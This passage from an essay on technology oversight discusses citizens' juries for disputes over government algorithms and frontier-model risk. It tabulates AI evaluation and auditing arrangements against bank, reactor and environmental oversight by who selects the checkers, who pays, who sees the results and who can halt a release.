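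A court like this would suit disputes over algorithms that governments use on citizens. In a case about a fraud-detection system, one expert might show how much money it recovers, and another how often it flags innocent people in poor districts. The jury would not need to understand the code to decide whether 20 false accusations for every fraud detected are too many. But it would need the error rates, and someone would have to make the government measure and disclose them. The Dutch government refused to show even judges how SyRI scored people.

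Finding out whether a frontier model could attack a hospital's network takes technical skill and weeks of testing, so a citizens' jury would be a poor way to do it. A jury would be better at deciding how much of that risk the public should accept once testers had described it. Jurors could also question the testers about who had paid them and what they had been unable to examine.

### Who selects, who pays, who sees and who can stop a release

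For the arrangements outside AI, the last column shows who could stop the risky activity.

| Arrangement | Who selects the checkers | Who pays | Who sees what | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors; AI companies give free model access | METR has employee-like access; the public sees redacted reports | Anthropic |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Employee-like access; no reporting standard yet | Anthropic |
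| White House accord | Each company | Each company | The accord sets no standard for access | Each company |
| Brundage and colleagues' auditing plan | Companies, from accredited auditors | Undecided | Auditors see private records; the public sees a summary | Companies, under pressure from customers and insurers |
| Anthropic's June 2026 plan | An agency, perhaps by lot | Perhaps a pooled fund or the government | Evaluators see unredacted reports; the public sees their review | An agency or a court, in some versions |
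| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | The government | Taxpayers | Whatever companies agree to share | The developer |
| Bank examiners | The regulator | The regulator | Examiners see the bank's records; their findings stay confidential | The regulator |
| Gujarat trial | Researchers, by lot | A central fund | Auditors measure emissions and report to the regulator | The state regulator |
| 1972 reactor hearings | The critics themselves | Mostly supporters of the critics | Test reports, leaked documents and sworn testimony | The AEC |
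| Tripartism | Groups compete for the role | Not settled | The group sees all that the regulator sees | The regulator, or a court if the group sues |
| Cambridge board | The city manager | The city | Testimony and laboratory safety plans | The city council |
| Pamuk's science court | The government, from ordinary citizens | The government | Evidence that rival experts present | The government, guided by the jury |
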